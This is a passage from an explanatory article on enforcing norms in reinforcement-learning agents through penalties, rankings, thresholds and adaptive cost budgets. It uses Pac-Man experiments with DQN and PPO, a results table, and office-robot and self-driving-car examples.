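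The same logic handles exceptions by giving more specific norms higher weights than general ones. The relative sizes of these weights matter here, so the designer has to adjust them together, as with a penalty and the rewards that offset it.

The penalties set earlier by trial and error for this pair of norms, 5 and 120, were about 1.7 and 1.8 times their computed minimums. That margin could be useful if the environment changed.

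### The car that never leaves the garage

The merchant that circles near its home is doing what a strict ranking requires, because staying there avoids every dangerous area and no amount of trade can compensate for entering one. For the office robot with the busy doorway, the algorithm would select the policy of never going out and compute a penalty just above 20 to enforce it. The robot would then be useless, even though the penalty was calculated correctly.

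In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Driving always carries some risk of a collision, so if staying in the garage carries none, a strict ranking keeps the car there, however small the risk on the road and however badly its owner needs to travel. They conclude that ranking norms requires some margin for error.

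An authority can state a strict ranking without choosing numbers, and under it no quantity of minor benefits can justify a serious violation. It works well when the agent can satisfy the top norm completely and still do its job, as with reporting spills when there is an intercom by the door. But where some risk of violating the top norm is unavoidable, the ranking leads the agent to minimise that risk, however much this harms the task or compliance with the other norms. A ranking that works in one building can therefore fail in another because of a small new risk.

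Neufeld and colleagues relax the ranking by scoring each policy as follows:

ζ = (average score / maximum score) + Σ b^rank(i) × (share of possible violations of norm i that the agent avoids)

Norms can share a rank, and a higher rank means higher priority. The number b sets how strict the ranking is. With b = 10 and two norms on adjacent ranks, a rise of one percentage point in the higher norm's violation rate is acceptable if the lower norm's rate falls by more than ten points. The score approaches a strict ranking as b grows, while all the norms and the task count about equally as b approaches 1.

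### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

Convex hull value iteration would be infeasible in Pac-Man, so Neufeld and colleagues search for penalties by training agents and comparing their ζ scores. The maze is 5 by 18 squares and contains 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two randomly moving ghosts. A food pellet is worth 10 points, a ghost 200 and a win 500. Pac-Man loses 1 point for each step and 500 for colliding with a ghost he can't eat, which also ends the game. The highest possible score is 1,795.

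They tested six sets of norms. Besides "vegan" (never eat a ghost), "hungry" (eat one before the score reaches 100) and the two together, these were:

- *Vegetarian*: the vegan norm, with permission to eat the blue ghost.
- *Hungry and vegetarian*: both norms, with permission to eat the blue ghost.
- *Hungry, vegan and penalty*: both norms, with a contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost.

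Neufeld and colleagues used preliminary runs with hand-set penalties to choose the better algorithm and the training time for each norm set. DQN needed only 2.5 million steps for the vegan norm, while PPO needed 20 million for sets that combined "hungry" with "vegan". An optimisation program then tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set, with every penalty between 50 and 5,000. For each combination, they trained five policies, tested each policy on 1,000 games and computed ζ with b = 10.

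This takes less computation than finding the hull, but still a lot. Training a policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search over 500 such policies takes about 2,500 core-hours. A designer who repeated the search after each change to the environment would need about another 2,500 core-hours each time.

When the vegan norm was the only one applied, raising its penalty reduced both violations and score until both levelled off. The search selected a penalty of 1,637, although a ghost is worth only 200 points. When the "hungry" and "vegan" norms were applied together, a high vegan penalty could increase violations of the "hungry" norm, and a high penalty for either norm lowered the score.

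Neufeld and colleagues then trained 20 new policies with the best penalties and tested each on 10,000 games. They also used the same penalties with the other algorithm. An asterisk marks the algorithm used in the search, and "second penalties" are an alternative set for the same norms.

| Norms | Algorithm | "Hungry" violations per game | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
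|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.647 | 3.71 (none forbidden) | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.727 | 3.64 (none forbidden) | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN* | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN* | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.121 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO* | 0.056 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
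| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO* | 0.036 | 1.032 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | DQN* | 0.173 | 0.206 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | PPO | 0.048 | 0.400 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry and vegetarian, second penalties | DQN* | 0.078 | 0.052 | 90% | 1,182 |
| Hungry and vegetarian, second penalties | PPO | 0.068 | 0.343 | 86% | 1,200 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | DQN | 0.119 | 0.860 | 77% | 856 |
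| Hungry, vegan and penalty | PPO* | 0.033 | 1.099 | 90% | 1,030 |

Pac-Man agents that obeyed the vegan norm by leaving the ghosts alone scored many fewer points than agents with no norms, but they won more often.

PPO handled the conflict between "hungry" and "vegan" well, though it ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games. DQN used the penalties tuned for PPO, and it missed the deadline in 40.6% of games and won only 18%. The results show that penalties found by a search also suit the learner used in the search, even though in theory the choice of algorithm shouldn't matter, because the optimal policy depends only on the environment and the rewards.

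The penalties aren't the whole explanation, since DQN had already done much worse than PPO on these norms with the hand-set penalties. But results on the last set of norms suggest that the penalties matter. That set contains the same conflict and one more norm, and its penalties came from a separate search. With it, DQN missed the deadline in only 11.9% of games and won 77%. Standing still was easy to learn, as DQN never violated that duty and PPO violated it about three times in 1,000 games.

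Penalties tuned for another algorithm can also make an agent more cautious than it needs to be. In the vegetarian games, DQN ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, while PPO ate only 0.73 with the same penalties. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had difficulty telling the ghosts apart. PPO broke the norm less often than DQN, but it gave up hundreds of points that the permission allowed it to earn.

The second penalties for "hungry and vegetarian" show that a search can stop before finding the best result. With them, DQN did better on both norms but scored about 40 points lower. For the same norms, Neufeld and colleagues found that higher values of b, which are closer to a strict ranking, brought only marginal improvements on "hungry" and a large increase in forbidden ghosts eaten. This is direct evidence for tolerating small risks, though only for one set of norms in one game.

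Agents that saw only the game's images and the automaton states also learned the simpler norms. DQN ate 0.001 ghosts per game under the vegan norm and 0.10 forbidden ghosts under the vegetarian one. Under "hungry", it missed the deadline in 14% of games and won 65%. Training on images failed for all three norm sets that combined "hungry" with a ban on eating ghosts. The penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, but the penalty for missing the deadline arrives long after the decision that caused it.

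On the vegan norm, the feature-based agents had fewer violations than two earlier methods that correct a learned policy by planning on an abstract model of the game. Those methods had 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game. The results were similar on the vegetarian norm.

Neufeld and colleagues trained, tuned and tested every Pac-Man agent in the same maze, so none of these experiments tests whether a policy or a set of penalties transfers to a new one. They also applied the search method to the merchant environment, where it found penalties that differed from the linear program's but led to the same policy. This supports reusing the method, though each environment still requires a new search.

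A new maze could change what Pac-Man must do to obey the norms. Eating a food pellet on each step earns 9 points after the deduction for moving, so the twelfth pellet takes the score past 100. If every route to a power pellet crossed twelve food pellets, Pac-Man could obey "hungry" only by first walking over empty squares to lower its score. A penalty tuned in the original maze might be too small to make that worthwhile.

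### Fixing the number of violations instead of the penalty

Assuming the agents learn well, the search can't find a policy that no penalty makes optimal, whatever the value of ζ. This is because training with penalties can only lead to policies in the convex hull. For the office robot with the busy doorway, every penalty other than exactly 20 leads to a robot that never reports or never goes out. Relaxing the ranking would only allow a choice between those two.

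Thresholds can avoid this problem. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes thresholded lexicographic selection, in which each objective has a minimum acceptable value. Suppose the robot treats each trip separately, and any action with at most 0.2 expected violations is acceptable. Going out is acceptable because it has 0.1 expected violations, but leaving a room with an unreported spill has at least 1 and is ruled out. The robot picks the acceptable action with the best task value, so it goes out and reports its spills.

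The threshold counts violations instead of points, so it still works when the gain from skipping a report rises from 4 to 20. But it depends on how common doorway spills are in the building. If they affected a quarter of all trips, going out would fail the test and the robot would stay in.

The designer can also set a budget for violations and have the penalty adjust automatically. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) does this for safety costs, such as touching a hazard, rather than for norms. The agent has to adapt to a new task without updating its trained network. It predicts the immediate cost of each action and makes costly actions less likely, with a multiplier λ controlling how much. After each episode, λ rises if the cost exceeded the budget and falls if it was lower.

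In five simulated environments, agents with the adjustable multiplier had lower average costs than agents without it, but in four of the five they also ended with lower returns. Kwon and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent will stay within its budget. They also used training tasks to set the maximum λ separately for each environment, so some tuning is still needed. Because λ starts at 0, the multiplier has no effect until the agent exceeds its budget.

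A simplified example shows what could happen to the office robot. Suppose it plans 100 trips a week and has a budget of 15 violations. Each week, the penalty rises by 0.24 for every violation over the budget or falls by 0.24 for every violation under it. The penalty starts at 5, and the robot always adopts the best policy for the current penalty. For three weeks it reports no spills and commits 40 violations a week. The penalty then reaches 23, so the robot stays in for a week, the penalty falls to 19.4, and the violations resume. In the long run the robot averages 15 violations a week, as the budget requires, but it never reports a spill.

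Changing the automaton as well as the penalty gives a better result. If doorway spills no longer count and the budget is zero, the penalty rises to 26.6 in three weeks. It stays there because the robot then reports every spill and commits no more violations. During those three weeks, the robot leaves about 90 spills unreported.
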